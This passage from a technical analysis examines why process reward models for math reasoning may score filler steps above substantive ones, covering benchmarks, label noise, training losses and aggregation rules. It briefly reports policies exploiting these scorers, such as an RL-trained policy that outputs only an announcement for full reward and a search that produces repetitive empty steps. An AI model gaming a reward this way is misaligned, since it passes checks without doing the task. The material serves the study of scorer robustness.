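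These lengths don't show how often a scorer chose a lengthened copy, because the paper doesn't give the average length of the 16 candidates and a scorer might choose a long original for being more complete. As a rough comparison, the PRM trained on PRM800K chose solutions with an average length of 556 among Llama-3-70B-Instruct's MATH500 solutions. A corrected version of that PRM chose solutions averaging 223 when the length penalty was so strong that length decided nearly everything. The ordinary choices were therefore much longer than the shortest available, but not necessarily padded.

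Choosing a lengthened copy also does not lower accuracy, since the copy has the same final answer as its original. Length bias lowers accuracy only when it makes the scorer rank a wrong solution above a right one.

### Almost no effect of verbosity in PRM-BiasBench

*Reward Under Attack* reports nearly the opposite result. Its dataset, PRM-BiasBench, pairs solutions from ProcessBench with copies edited by GPT-4o. Four types of edit should leave the score unchanged and four should lower it. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a solution's score is its lowest step score. For Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, it is the last step score, because this scorer estimates the chance of success. The table shows the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

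| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made longer | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made shorter | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
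| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Longer versions scored slightly lower than the originals, but so did shorter and rephrased ones. The drops probably come from the rewriting rather than the added length. For these two scorers, the verbosity shift of a whole solution is close to zero.

The lower half of the table is about whether a scorer accepts solutions that it should reject. This is similar to what a false positive rate measures, but the table records average changes in score. Replacing the question with an unrelated one lowered the Qwen scorer's scores by only 0.32 and the Skywork scorer's by only 0.20, no more than removing the question did. This matters for filler because the usefulness of a step depends on the problem. "A rectangle has four corners" is useless for finding an area but could be useful in a problem about corners. A scorer that gives a solution most of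 its original score under the wrong question probably gives little weight to usefulness. The Qwen scorer does use the question in some way, however, since changing the numbers in it lowered scores by 0.85.

The averages for unrelated questions conflict with the paper's text. The text says that the Skywork scorer's changes peak near −0.8 and that the Qwen scorer mostly fails to detect the mismatch, but the table shows a larger average drop for the Qwen scorer. The table also gives the Skywork changes a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of them can be −0.8 or lower (by the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality). A peak near −0.8 is hard to reconcile with that limit, so either the text or the table is probably wrong. The verbosity results are more reliable because the text, plots and table agree.

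The paper's example of added verbosity also shows why pairs need checking. The original step divides both sides of an equation by 4, writes "8x/4 = 12/4" and concludes that x = 3, when the correct value is 1.5. The longer version repeats the mistake and adds the equation 8x = 12, which the original leaves implicit. The error may have come from ProcessBench, which includes flawed solutions. But for this type of edit, GPT-4o checks whether the two versions agree, and these two do. If a scorer gives both a score near zero because of the arithmetic, the pair is little evidence of how length affects the score of a correct step.

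A further check may have made the scorers look more stable than they are. The researchers manually inspected only the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5, and dropped those with confounding factors. If faulty pairs are about as common among the smaller changes, this removed large changes more often than small ones. The average verbosity effect is so small that this probably matters little for the mean, but it could hide rare cases in which padding changes a score drastically.

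### Explaining the disagreement over length

*CoLD* plots the scores of individual steps, while *Reward Under Attack* reduces each solution to its lowest or last step score. If every step scores higher after rewriting, the minimum rises too, but when only some steps score higher, the minimum can fall even though the average rises. For example, if rewriting changes the scores of the three rectangle steps from 0.95, 0.93 and 0.96 to 0.99, 0.92 and 0.99, the average rises by 0.02 while the minimum falls by 0.01. Random variation also tends to lower the minimum, which might explain why the Qwen scorer's result fell slightly after every type of rewriting. It can't explain why the Skywork scorer's results fell too, because only the last step counts there.

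The effect on the minimum score also depends on how much of each solution GPT-4o rewrote. The printed examples each show a single step. If the edits often changed one step out of ten, the lowest score would usually belong to one of the other nine and might hardly change, whatever effect length had on the edited step's score.

Scores near the ceiling are a more convincing explanation for the Qwen scorer than for the Skywork scorer. Changing the numbers in the question lowered the Qwen scorer's scores by 0.85 on average. Scores range from 0 to 1, so the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85. If the verbosity edits started from the same solutions, added length could have raised the average by at most 0.15. The same reasoning shows only that the Skywork scorer's original average was at least 0.45, so its scores may have had plenty of room to rise, but they didn't.

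A ceiling also makes small shifts more important for selection. If the best candidates all score between 0.990 and 0.999, a shift of 0.002 can decide which one a system picks, but it disappears in an average rounded to two decimals. So a scorer could look unaffected in PRM-BiasBench and still lead a system to choose long solutions. However, the average changes were slightly negative, so many solutions would have to gain a little from added length while a few lost more. The paper doesn't report the share of pairs whose scores rose or the change in logits, either of which would help show whether this happened.

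The scorers also differ. The main experiments in *CoLD* use the Math-Shepherd PRM and a PRM trained on PRM800K, neither of which appears in PRM-BiasBench. The only clear overlap is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, for which *CoLD* reports only the lengths of the chosen solutions. These were unusually long in one setting and unusually short in another, which is compatible with a verbosity shift of zero.

Finally, the rewriting may have affected the two sets of solutions differently. The solutions in *CoLD* come from two older mathematics models and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and some of the steps are terse. Expanding a terse step can make its reasoning more explicit, which might justify a higher score. The steps in ProcessBench solutions are already fairly complete because a language model regrouped the text, so extra words probably add less to them.

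The evidence against a large verbosity shift in these two named scorers is better than the evidence for one in process reward models generally. *CoLD* makes it likely that some scorer favours longer steps, but it gives neither the size of the effect nor the scorer's name, so testers can't use it to predict how a particular model will behave. The simplest way to resolve the disagreement would be to run both sets of rewritten steps through the same scorers and report the change in score for each step, keeping repeated and rewritten text separate.

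### Restatements as extra steps

The test by Shihab and colleagues bears more directly on filler because each restatement gets its own score. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, restatements raised the mean score by over 10% in more than a fifth of the solutions. But the average change in score was −0.027, a figure the paper gives only for this PRM.

The restatements' own scores can be estimated from this average. In a solution with three original steps and two restatements, as in the paper's example, the restatements make up two fifths of the mean. If the original steps keep their scores, a drop of 0.027 means that the restatements score about 0.07 (0.027/0.4) below the original average. The deliberate errors in half of the solutions probably lowered that average, so the gap between restatements and correct steps would be even larger. The Math-Shepherd PRM therefore seems to score restatements somewhat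 below correct steps on average, although many individual restatements may still outscore correct steps.

Restatements can lower scores on average and still greatly raise the scores of a fifth of the solutions, because the weakest solutions gain the most. Suppose that a solution's score is the mean of its step scores and that every restatement scores 0.6. Adding two restatements lowers a strong three-step solution from 0.90 to 0.78 but raises a weak one from 0.30 to 0.42, a gain of 40%.

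This alone wouldn't explain why the scores became less correlated with correctness, because the correlation stays the same if every score moves the same fraction of the way towards 0.6. It falls if the share of restatements varies between solutions, or if the scorer gives restatements widely varying scores. The varying share seems to play some part. For the Qwen scorer, the correlation fell by 0.108 on GSM8K problems and by 0.089 overall, and the GSM8K solutions were shorter, so each inserted step carried more weight.

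Much of this depends on averaging the step scores. As a control, Shihab and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct give each whole solution a single verdict. Restatements lowered the correlation between its verdicts and correctness by only 0.010, from 0.340. Restatements get no scores of their own in this setup, so they can't dilute an average, and the small drop doesn't show that this model is better at recognising filler.

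Averaging also makes the results hard to compare with those of *Reward Under Attack*, even where the scorers have the same name. *Reward Under Attack* used the minimum step score as the solution's score for the Qwen scorer, and under that rule an extra restatement can raise a solution's score only by changing the scores of the original steps. The two papers may also have tested different Skywork models, because one lists a version with 8 billion parameters and the other uses versions with 1.5 and 7 billion.

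Putting phrases such as "Clearly" before each step is similar to a verbosity shift, but it adds confidence as well as a little length, so a change in score could be due to either. The phrases affected the other PRMs less than the Qwen scorer. Among those other PRMs, the share of solutions gaining more than 10% ranged from 2.8% for RLHFlow-PRM-8B to 9.5% for the Skywork scorer. The mean score from the Math-Shepherd PRM barely changed (−0.003).

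All the results for restatements come from three similar templates. In the paper's worked example, one of them reads "Let me restate: a is now defined", which doesn't repeat the value of a. Policies write many other kinds of filler, and announcements may score differently. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Reward Under Attack*, a policy trained on the Qwen scorer ended up writing only an announcement, which received a reward of 1.0.

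### Redundancy as an error

One category of PRMBench tests whether a scorer flags redundant steps. To do well, the scorer has to give inserted redundant steps low scores without also flagging the correct steps around them. This is hard for scorers whose training data labeled neutral steps as positive, because they were trained to give high scores to correct but useless steps.

A result in this category can't be converted into an outrank rate, because flagging depends on a threshold as well as the order of the scores. If a scorer gives redundant steps 0.70 and substantive steps 0.90, a threshold of 0.5 misses every redundant step, yet the outrank rate is zero. If it gives redundant steps 0.45 and a difficult but correct step 0.40, the same threshold flags the redundant steps correctly, but they still outrank the correct one.

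PRMBench also inserts redundant steps into finished solutions that still contain the useful steps. During a search, however, a redundant step can replace a useful one. To estimate the damage from that, a tester would have to remove the inserted step, score the original next step after the same prefix and compare its score with the inserted step's.

### A language model that marks long steps down

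Murugaboopathy and colleagues report an apparent preference for brevity. They had GPT-5-mini (listed as gpt-5.4-mini in the paper's settings) rate 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound, then compared its ratings with the human labels. They counted only steps with positive human labels as sound, so neutral steps were grouped with wrong ones as unsound. This makes the data more relevant to filler than most.

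| Step length in characters | Number of steps | Sound according to people | Sound according to GPT-5-mini | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% | −10.1 |
| 50–100 | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| 100–200 | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% | −7.6 |
| 200–500 | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% | −29.9 |

(Another 188 steps were longer than 500 characters, with differences of about −30 points.)

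The long and short steps differ in content, so these figures don't measure a verbosity shift. They also don't decline steadily with length, since GPT-5-mini was stricter on the shortest steps than on those of 50 to 200 characters. The drop comes above 200 characters, a range that includes only 3% of the steps.

The drop for long steps may be due to their position in the solution. GPT-5-mini approved 92.4% of steps in the first fifth of a solution, slightly more than people did (89.7%), but only 59.9% in the last fifth, where people approved 92.1%. Long steps tend to come late, and their shortfall of about 30 points is no larger than the 32-point shortfall for the last fifth, so length may have no effect of its own. Length can't explain the effect of position in the same way, because even if every step over 200 characters were in the last fifth, those steps would account for only about a third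 of the shortfall there.

In a regression that included step type and position, human approval rose with step length, with a coefficient of 0.46 on the logarithm of the token count. The coefficient for GPT-5-mini's ratings was 0.03. If these figures are right, the human labels favoured longer steps but the model's ratings did not. The figures may be unreliable, because the intercept and the coefficient for computation steps are identical in all three columns of the table, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

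The result for restatements depends even more on position. In the last fifth of a solution, GPT-5-mini approved them at a rate 43.9 points below the human rate, the largest gap for any type of step. Many of these steps probably aren't filler, so the gap isn't good evidence that the model rejects filler. The paper's example of a restatement is "Thus the answer is 42." A sentence like that near the end of a solution often gives the final answer, so people had reason to approve of it.

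Restatements are more likely to be filler early in a solution, for example when a policy repeats the numbers in the problem before using them. In the first fifth of solutions, GPT-5-mini approved restatements 9.7 points more often than people did, and verification steps 13.7 points more often. It must have accepted some early restatements that people had marked neutral or wrong. This is the only part of the data that resembles a test on filler, and it suggests that GPT-5-mini is lenient.

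Even this result is uncertain, because GPT-5-mini also assigned the step types. A second model, GLM-5.2, classified 33 of the steps that GPT-5-mini had labeled restatements and gave only nine the same label. It labeled most of the others computation or inference.

GPT-5-mini was also poor at separating steps that people had rated positive from steps they hadn't. On a sample of 84 of each, its verdicts were right 57.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues told it about its errors, it became less strict, but its accuracy on this sample barely changed, at 58.3%. A rater like this would be of little use for choosing between a filler step and a substantive one, because its yes-or-no verdicts would often tie, and when they differed, the difference would only weakly reflect what people consider progress.

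## Why a scorer prefers filler

Many step scorers learn from labels that don't distinguish filler from useful steps. A scorer that reproduces these labels will rate "Let's solve this step by step" highly, so a small difference in score can place this filler above the half-perimeter step. That difference can come from uncertainty about real claims, noise in the labels, the training loss or features of the text that have little to do with mathematics.

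### A correct step that claims nothing

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, define a correct step by two rules. If every step of a solution is correct, the final answer is right. If any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. They conclude that a step is correct if at least one solution with the right answer contains it after the same prefix:

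$$r(p_i, s_i) = \mathbf{1}\big[\sigma(p_i, s_i) > 0\big],$$

where $\sigma(p_i, s_i)$ is the probability that a correct solution from the policy begins with this prefix and step.

Filler after a sound prefix always scores 1 on this test. If the prefix is sound, some continuation of it reaches the right answer, and that continuation still works if a true but empty sentence comes before it. The policy could write this longer solution, if only rarely, because a language model gives every string of words some probability. The half-perimeter step also scores 1, and no step can score higher, however useful it is. A scorer that computed the formula exactly would therefore give both steps in every pair the same score.

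(The rules describe an idealised policy. Real ones sometimes reach the right answer through a wrong step, which the second rule excludes. That makes the definition unreliable for wrong steps, but it gives no reason to fail filler.)

Real scorers can't check every claim, and this can turn the tie into a preference for filler. Any number in a calculation could be wrong, while an announcement contains no numbers. Suppose a scorer can't distinguish the half-perimeter step from similar-looking calculations, 95% of which are correct, and 99% of announcements have a positive label. Its best estimates are then 0.95 and 0.99, the same scores that put the announcement first in the rectangle example. Both scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match how often such steps are correct, and cross-entropy training pushes scores toward calibration.

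### Whether the high score is an error

One view is that the scorer is right to give filler a high score, and the mistake is to take that score to mean the step is worth writing next. This fits the distinction that Zhang and colleagues draw between PRMs and value models. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, call correctness "an intrinsic property of the reasoning trajectory" that should not depend on the policy. By that standard, filler that contains no error should get full marks.

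This view has a practical advantage because a correctness score means the same thing whichever policy wrote the step, while progress depends on the policy.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues also suggests that the problem lies in how PRM scores are used. Their method generates many solutions in parallel and, after each step, copies promising partial solutions and drops weak ones. Performance did not improve when they chose which to copy using correctness scores from a PRM trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to the fact that correctness scores don't reflect how likely the policy is to finish correctly from each point.

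The opposing view is that a useful scorer must reward progress. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, argue that correctness doesn't determine how much credit a step deserves. A successful solution can contain both a decisive transformation and a harmless restatement, but the restatement should earn less. They base this on the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a shared payoff according to what each participant adds. It gives nothing to a participant who never changes the payoff.

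The classical rule averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. Most solutions make no sense with their steps shuffled, so Bao and colleagues also consider the case where only the original order is allowed. They prove that the credit for a step then reduces to

$$\phi_i = v(s_1, \dots, s_i) - v(s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}),$$

where $v$ is the value of the steps so far. If $v$ is the chance of a correct final answer, this is the progress label of Setlur and colleagues. The fixed order also deals with repetition. If two steps state the same fact, averaging over both orders would split the credit between them, while the fixed order gives all of it to the first.

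Feng and colleagues derive a related quantity from statistics. They weight each partial solution by the square root of the ratio between its chance of success after the step and its chance before. Filler that leaves the chance at 0.80 gets a weight of 1, and a step that raises it from 0.80 to 0.85 gets 1.03.

The right view depends on what the scorer is for. A high score for filler does no harm when the task is to find the first mistake. The second view is more convincing when a system has to choose the next step, because filler can take a useful step's place. A score of 0.99 for filler is therefore a defect in a scorer that its developer recommends for search, but not in one offered as an error detector.

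### How Monte Carlo labels treat filler

Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of success, so they could in principle separate filler from substantive steps. Filler that has no effect on the policy leaves that chance unchanged, so it gets the same value as the prefix. A substantive step should usually raise the chance, but often by too little for a few rollouts to detect.

Suppose the true chance of success is 0.80 after the filler step and 0.85 after the substantive step. With $n$ rollouts from each, the difference between the two estimates averages 0.05 and has a standard deviation of

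$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15}{n}}.$$

With 10 rollouts, the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates is 0.170, over three times the true difference. Under a normal approximation, filler gets the higher estimate about 38% of the time. With 100 rollouts, the standard deviation falls to 0.054 and the probability to about 18%.

The approximation in effect splits ties evenly, which matters for small samples. In an exact calculation for 10 rollouts, filler scores higher than the correct step 27% of the time and ties with it 23% of the time.

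In this example, hard labels almost completely remove the difference between the two steps. With eight rollouts, filler gets a 0 only if all eight fail, which would happen about three times in a million. Hard labels can separate the two steps only where success is rare. If the chance of success were 0.10 after filler and 0.15 after the substantive step, filler would get a 1 in 57% of cases and the substantive step in 73%.

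Hard labels carry the least information about progress, but a developer who wants to find errors still has good reason to choose them. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more of the eight rollouts to succeed before a step counted as correct. At the strictest threshold, the PRM scored 29.5 for finding the first wrong step, compared with 40.2 when a single success was enough. After they removed examples on which a judge model and the Monte Carlo labels disagreed about the location of the error, hard labels gave a score of 66.5 and soft labels 49.3. They attribute this gap to soft labels giving many fully correct steps a value below 1, which makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart.

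### What training averages away

With enough data, a scorer could learn the right order even if each pair of labels has a 38% chance of being in the wrong order, so the outrank rate need not be 38%. A scorer learns from hundreds of thousands of steps, and its loss is lowest when its score equals the average label of the steps it can't tell apart. Random errors therefore tend to cancel. Over 1,000 similar pairs with 10 rollouts per step, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.005, a tenth of the true difference.

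The scorer's own errors may not cancel in this way. If its estimate for each step has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, filler will still outrank the substantive step about 24% of the time.

More importantly, filler can have a higher true value than a correct step. The chance of success from a prefix is the average over all the next steps that the policy might write:

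$$V(p) = \sum_s \pi(s \mid p)\, Q(p, s),$$

where $\pi(s \mid p)$ is the probability that the policy writes step $s$. Since neutral filler inherits $V(p)$, it outranks every step that is worse than this average, including correct ones. The table gives an invented example for the rectangle problem.

| Next step | How often the policy writes it | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Length and width add up to half the perimeter, 13 cm." | 60% | 0.85 |
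| "2(8 + w) = 26" | 30% | 0.78 |
| A wrong step, which the policy sometimes corrects later | 10% | 0.56 |

The weighted average is 0.80, so filler ranks above the equation. The equation is correct and useful, but it leads this policy to make slightly more mistakes. More rollouts would only confirm this ranking.

Self-correction is another systematic source of wrong labels. A rollout model that notices and fixes a mistake can reach the right answer from a wrong step, which then gets a good label. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven rollout models with human labels in the PRM800K test set. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%, and larger models didn't reliably agree more with the human labels. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. Raising the number of rollouts didn't remove the mismatch.

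When a judge model discounted rollouts that had succeeded only by correcting the step, agreement rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%, so self-correction explains part of the mismatch. A model that can recover from almost any step will give wrong, filler and useful steps nearly the same label.

### From checking steps to predicting the answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that some PRMs have drifted from scoring steps towards scoring final answers. In the solutions that each PRM picked from eight candidates, they recorded how often the lowest step score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer.

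| Scorer | Lowest score on the last step |
|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | 54.6% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 44.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.2% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the Math-Shepherd data | 9.8% |

When the last step has the lowest score, it largely determines the solution's score under the minimum rule. A scorer that gives the last step the lowest score may give earlier steps high scores that barely differ, so that minor features of the text determine whether filler or a substantive step scores higher. The role of these minor features is an inference, since the percentages don't compare filler with substantive steps.

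Zhang and colleagues attribute the drift to developers optimising PRMs for best-of-N results. Monte Carlo labels might also contribute, since they depend on final answers, but they can't be the whole explanation. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and the last scorer in the table were both trained on Math-Shepherd labels, yet their figures are 44.5% and 9.8%. The starting model and other details of training must also matter a lot.

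### Imbalanced data and separate losses

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* puts the blame on the balance of the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of full solutions are. One mistake is enough to spoil a solution, so even a failed solution contributes many positive steps. (If steps were independent, a solution of about six steps would produce both figures.) The paper argues that cross-entropy training on such data makes a scorer too ready to approve. It gives these rates for PRMBench:

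| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |

Four of the five accept correct steps much more reliably than they reject wrong ones. The exception, GenPRM-7B, rejects nearly half of the correct steps. The imbalance in PRM800K also can't directly explain the result for the Qwen scorer, because Zhang and colleagues trained it on their own synthetic data. That data may have a similar imbalance, but the 73.1% figure doesn't apply to it. And GPT-4o, a general language model used as a judge, still accepts over 40% of the wrong steps.

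More direct evidence shows that the training loss affects how often the Qwen scorer accepts wrong steps. The paper compares two losses for further training the scorer on the same steps. Ordinary cross-entropy, which treats each step separately, lowered the false positive rate from 69.3% to 67.3%. A pairwise loss, which compares a correct step with a wrong one after the same prefix, lowered it to 61.8%.

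These results support the argument about filler only indirectly, because they mostly concern wrong steps. An excess of positive labels tends to raise all scores. In the simplest case, it adds the same constant to every logit, which would raise the false positive rate but leave the order of the steps, and therefore the outrank rate, unchanged.

It probably matters more that the loss treats each step separately. If filler and the half-perimeter step are both labelled 1, cross-entropy pushes both scores towards 1, regardless of which is higher. A pairwise loss could correct the order, but only if a label marks the filler as the worse step.

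Results in PRMBench's redundancy category give some support for this. The Qwen scorer got 49.1, which is close to chance and its lowest result across the nine categories. After the paper's full training method reduced the false positive rate to 47.1%, the redundancy result was still at most 53.5. Training a scorer to reject wrong steps seems to do little to help it recognize useless ones.

### Surface features of the text

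A scorer may also give text a high score because it resembles good solutions. *Reward Under Attack* describes scorers that reward answers for sounding like careful reasoning, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that PRMs tend to select responses with similar underlying patterns. Filler can easily benefit from this, since phrases like "Let's solve this step by step" are common in well-organised solutions.

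In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked for such features inside Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to explain why this scorer helped ordinary mathematics models but not reasoning models, which write long deliberations before answering. They used 12,000 steps from each policy to train a linear probe for each of the scorer's layers. A linear probe is a simple model, trained here to predict the final score from the activity in that layer.

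For the ordinary models, probes on the early layers predicted almost nothing, and only those in the second half of the network were accurate. For the reasoning models, a probe on the second layer explained over 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers mostly represent words and local patterns, so the scores may depend on the steps' appearance. Alternatively, reasoning models may write many short or formulaic steps that are easy to recognise. The probes show that the scores are predictable, but not whether such steps score high or low.

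Dontsov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In layer 15 of 28, they looked for features that responded much more strongly to text from reasoning models. They compared 108 combinations of models and datasets, using 72 to find candidates and 36 to check them. Of the 50 features they identified, 40 responded to formatting, such as white space, special characters and punctuation. The other ten responded to mathematical content or the way people write about it.

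Dontsov and colleagues chose features that distinguish two kinds of text. Such features may have little or no effect on the score, so the result doesn't show that formatting accounts for 80% of it. Reasoning models do format their text differently, and a scorer that handled this difference correctly might still have internal features that respond to it. A stronger test would switch these features off and check whether the scores change, especially whether filler and substantive steps change order. The autoencoders are public, so others could try this on the same scorer.

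In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the scorer's input by removing the question, removing half of the solution, pairing solutions with the wrong question or replacing the numbers in the question. For the scorer they examined most closely, a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, removing the question generally changed the scores least, while replacing the numbers in it had a much larger effect, especially on grade-school problems. The table shows the average accuracy on four problem sets when PRMs chose among several solutions.

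| What the PRM saw | Qwen policy, Skywork PRM, best of 16 | Llama policy, RLHFlow PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No PRM used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Solution without its first half | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Solution without its second half | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

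Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether the text is consistent. The table supports this, although the drop without the question is small partly because the PRM itself adds little. In the first column, the PRM adds only 2.1 points and loses 0.4 of them when the question is missing. In the second column, it adds 8.2 points and loses 1.9.

Removing the question is also a weaker test than it seems, because the solution often reveals what the question was. The sentence "We know that the perimeter is 26 cm and the length is 8 cm" is filler when the question is present, but without the question it gives the scorer nearly everything it needs.

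If a scorer measures consistency, restatements should do particularly well. They repeat the right numbers, agree with the question and add nothing that could conflict with the rest of the solution. The half-perimeter step contains a new number, 13, which the scorer has to derive to check the step's consistency. Announcements contain no numbers, so they may benefit less. None of these experiments tested this prediction, but reporting outrank rates separately for restatements and announcements could test it.

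### Finding the cause in a given scorer

The documentation may define the labels and specify whether filler is in the same class as useful steps. If it doesn't, a few changes to the pair test can help determine this.

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same announcement after easy and hard prefixes | Scores stay high | The scorer measures correctness |
| | Scores follow the chance of success | The scorer measures value |
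| Group pairs by how hard the substantive step is to verify | Filler wins mostly against hard steps | The scorer is unsure about real claims |
| Pair correct steps with wrong ones | Wrong steps often win too | The scorer is weak in general, perhaps because of noisy labels or its training loss |
| Change line breaks and typesetting but keep the words | The winner changes | Surface features influence the score |

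The first check should use correct prefixes, because a correctness scorer may also give low scores to everything that follows a mistake. The best-performing aggregation rule is another clue. When Zhang and colleagues used a PRM trained on hard Monte Carlo labels to pick the best of eight solutions, ranking by the last step's score gave 66.7% correct answers and ranking by the minimum step score gave 64.1%. With a PRM trained on human labels, the minimum did better, at 65.6% compared with 64.7% for the last step. These differences are small, so this clue is weaker evidence than the first check.

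Changing the question can show whether a step's score depends on its usefulness. If the question gives the same measurements of the rectangle but asks how many corners it has, "A rectangle has four corners" becomes the useful step and the half-perimeter step becomes filler, though both are still true. A scorer that measures progress should reverse their order. If the order stays the same, the scorer may be measuring correctness or reacting to surface features, and the formatting check can help distinguish the two.

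For a value scorer, the tester also needs to know whether filler has the lower value, which takes many rollouts from the policy that will use the scorer. Making the difference between 0.80 and 0.85 twice its standard error would take about 460 rollouts from each step. If filler has the higher value, the scorer has estimated its target correctly, and cleaner labels of the same kind won't change the order. If the substantive step has the higher value but scores lower, the cause could be noisy labels or the scorer's limited ability to learn from them. Retraining on a sample with more rollouts per step, but with the same steps and training method, would help separate these explanations.

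## What happens when a system searches or trains on the scores

A scorer's preference for filler matters only once a system acts on the scores, and most systems first combine the step scores into one score per solution. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, and the policy then adds three filler steps that score 0.98 each. The table shows the combined scores under five aggregation rules, assuming the real steps keep their scores. The last column is for a "solution" with only one filler step and no other steps.

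| Rule | Three real steps | Three real steps, then three filler steps | One filler step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Sum | 2.20 | 5.14 | 0.98 |
| Last step | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.378 | 0.356 | 0.98 |

Padding raises the mean whenever a filler step scores above the current mean, and enough filler brings any solution close to 0.98, even a wrong one. For example, suppose a second solution contains an error that the PRM scores low, giving step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Its mean of 0.67 is below the first solution's 0.73, but one filler step raises it to 0.745. The sum is even easier to inflate, because every step with a positive score increases it. Under the last-step rule, filler affects the score only if it comes last, so one empty closing sentence replaces a score of 0.7 with 0.98.

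The minimum and the product of the step scores don't reward added filler, but they favour solutions with few steps. Each extra step multiplies the product by a number below 1, so ten steps at 0.97 give 0.74, while two steps at 0.9 give 0.81. An extra step doesn't automatically lower the minimum, but each additional real step is another chance of a low score.

Both rules also give a higher score when the policy leaves out its weakest step, so using the minimum doesn't prevent solutions made only of filler. A solution consisting of one announcement has a minimum of 0.98, compared with 0.60 for the real solution. Only the sum scores the announcement lower, and three announcements reverse that (2.94 against 2.20).

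Systems combine step scores in different ways. *TrajSelector* (2025), a best-of-N system with a 0.6-billion-parameter scorer, averages them. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for scorers trained as classifiers and the minimum for those with other real-valued outputs. Zhang and colleagues argue that the rule should depend on the training labels. A product or minimum suits scores that estimate whether each step is correct. Monte Carlo scores estimate future success, so the last step's score already reflects the earlier steps.

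The type of scorer also affects how well a closing filler step can hide a weak solution. An accurate value scorer gives "And we're done!" the same value as the steps before it, about 0.2 if the solution has a 20% chance of being right. A scorer that judges only whether this sentence is correct might give it 0.98.

In ordinary best-of-N, the rule for turning step scores into a solution score matters less than this arithmetic suggests. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write eight solutions to each problem in 23 problem sets, and used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to choose among them. Average accuracy was 72.7% with the last step's score, 72.2% with the minimum, 72.1% with the mean and 72.0% with the product. These differences are within the noise. The mean probably did as well as the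 minimum because the policy wrote the solutions without being optimized to raise their scores.

Summing the step scores reached only 67.6%, below a plain majority vote (71.4%). This is to be expected, because a sum favours longer solutions. If most steps score about 0.9, an error that drops one step to 0.1 lowers the total by 0.8, but one additional step adds about 0.9, which more than offsets the loss.

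### Search

Search gives filler steps more chances to be selected, because the PRM influences every step. Cinquin and colleagues found that a beam search that kept four partial solutions and sampled six next steps reached 71.8%, no better than best-of-eight. Choosing the top-scoring step each time gave 71.6% with six proposed steps and 71.2% with 20. One reason may be that early scores are less reliable. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps before the end.

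There was no sign of padding in these searches. Solutions from the beam search averaged 9.2 steps, compared with 9.7 for ordinary samples, although some of the 9.2 could be filler that displaced useful steps. (The paper also lists far fewer output tokens for beam search, about 9 million against 82 million. The larger figure seems to include all eight candidates, so one solution per problem would come to about 10 million.)

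A stronger search on another scorer did produce filler. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) tested a PaLM 2 model on MATH problems, with search budgets of up to 256 solutions and a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels. Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind it at large ones. On easy problems, its accuracy dropped as the budget grew. The paper attributes this to exploitation of the PRM, citing some solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little information and others that had only one or two steps.

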